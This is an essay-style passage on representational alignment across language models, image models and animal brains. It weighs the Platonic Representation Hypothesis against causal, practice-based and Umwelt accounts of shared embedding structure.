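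Interventions can also test whether a matched direction has the same use in two systems. The experiment that moved a word's vector from a language model into an image-processing model tested this in networks, and the second model then named a different object. In animals, researchers could find a direction in one macaque's neural responses, align it with a second macaque's responses and stimulate the second animal along it. If the same behaviour changed in the same way, that would be much better evidence of shared content than a high similarity score. It would not be conclusive, because stimulation can create patterns that never occur naturally. A lack of effect would also be hard to interpret, because other neurons might compensate.

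### Where the shared structure comes from

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that embeddings of text, images, sounds and brain activity have a common structure. They take no position on the separate claims that this structure is growing, that it is accurate, and that its accuracy is increasing. They reject the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which they take to be the claim that the structure represents the fundamental level of reality.

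One argument is that embeddings align even for things that do not exist. "Dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in English, and the Portuguese word for dragon is close to the Portuguese words for serpent and monster. Other words, such as "hot" and "cold", may describe the perceiver as much as the world. If someone warms one hand and cools the other, then puts both in the same water, the water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one.

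These are good reasons to doubt that every shared relation reflects fundamental reality. But Huh and colleagues proposed something weaker, a shared statistical model of the events that produce the data. Ramidi and Scharp infer the stronger claim largely from the allegory of the cave. A statistical model of the world could include how people write about dragons, since those people are part of the world.

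Ramidi and Scharp's own explanation is causal. Things occur together in human experience, people create texts and pictures with corresponding patterns, and embeddings encode those patterns. They apply this to a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a clever octopus taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages but has never seen a coconut. Ramidi and Scharp suggest that an octopus with a camera could align its own images with the islanders' words and so work out what "coconut" refers to.

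This would require the two spaces to match closely, but in retests of convergence, image and language models agreed mainly on broad distinctions. Some of the evidence that Ramidi and Scharp review is also weak. In one study of people listening to stories, the similarities among electrical brain responses to words had correlations of only 0.06 and 0.09 with the similarities among word representations in two language models. Ramidi and Scharp therefore overstate the match when they call the aligned spaces "near-isomorphic".

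They also consider other sources of the common structure. It could come from the algorithms, because many training methods pull matched examples together and spread the rest over a sphere, which gives separate embeddings a similar shape. It could come from human brains, because people design cameras for the light they can see and audio equipment for the sounds they can hear. Or it could reflect conditions on Earth, such as its gravity and atmosphere, which an intelligence from another planet might not share.

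Comparing two brains avoids the first explanation, since no training algorithm produced either of them. It only partly avoids the second, because people still choose the photographs and sounds. Comparing animals can't test the third, because they all live on Earth. Ramidi and Scharp suggest building a simulated world with a known structure, training separate models on its images, sounds and descriptions, and checking whether they recover that structure. Changing the simulation's physics could show how much the result depends on conditions like Earth's.

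*Reality and Practice*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives human activity a larger role. It draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which the members of a category may resemble one another in overlapping ways without all sharing a single feature. On this reading, vision and language are connected because people use words while dealing with a physical world that constrains them, and the geometry that models converge on reflects these changing practices at one point in time.

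If so, models trained on texts from different periods should differ where usage has changed. "Tablet", for example, should have moved from stones and pills towards computers. The account does less to explain the match between human and macaque visual cortex, because macaques do not use human language. Inheritance or the shapes of objects would explain that match more easily.

### Overlapping perceptual worlds

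Koepke and colleagues compare image and language models to the *Umwelten* described in a 1934 book by Uexküll and Georg Kriszat. A tick's *Umwelt* consists largely of temperature differences and a bat's consists largely of echoes, so the two may have little in common.

Koepke and colleagues use the idea to distinguish missing information from information that is organised differently. Longer captions closed only part of the gap between image and language models, so the team attributes the rest to differences in organisation.

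The comparison between image networks and animals is loose, because a tick needs a mammal's warmth to find blood, whereas an image network has no such needs. Among real animals, shared stimuli can reveal only part of what each species represents. A dog's and a person's responses to the same photographs may match, but the photographs do not test how the dog represents the many smells that the person cannot detect.
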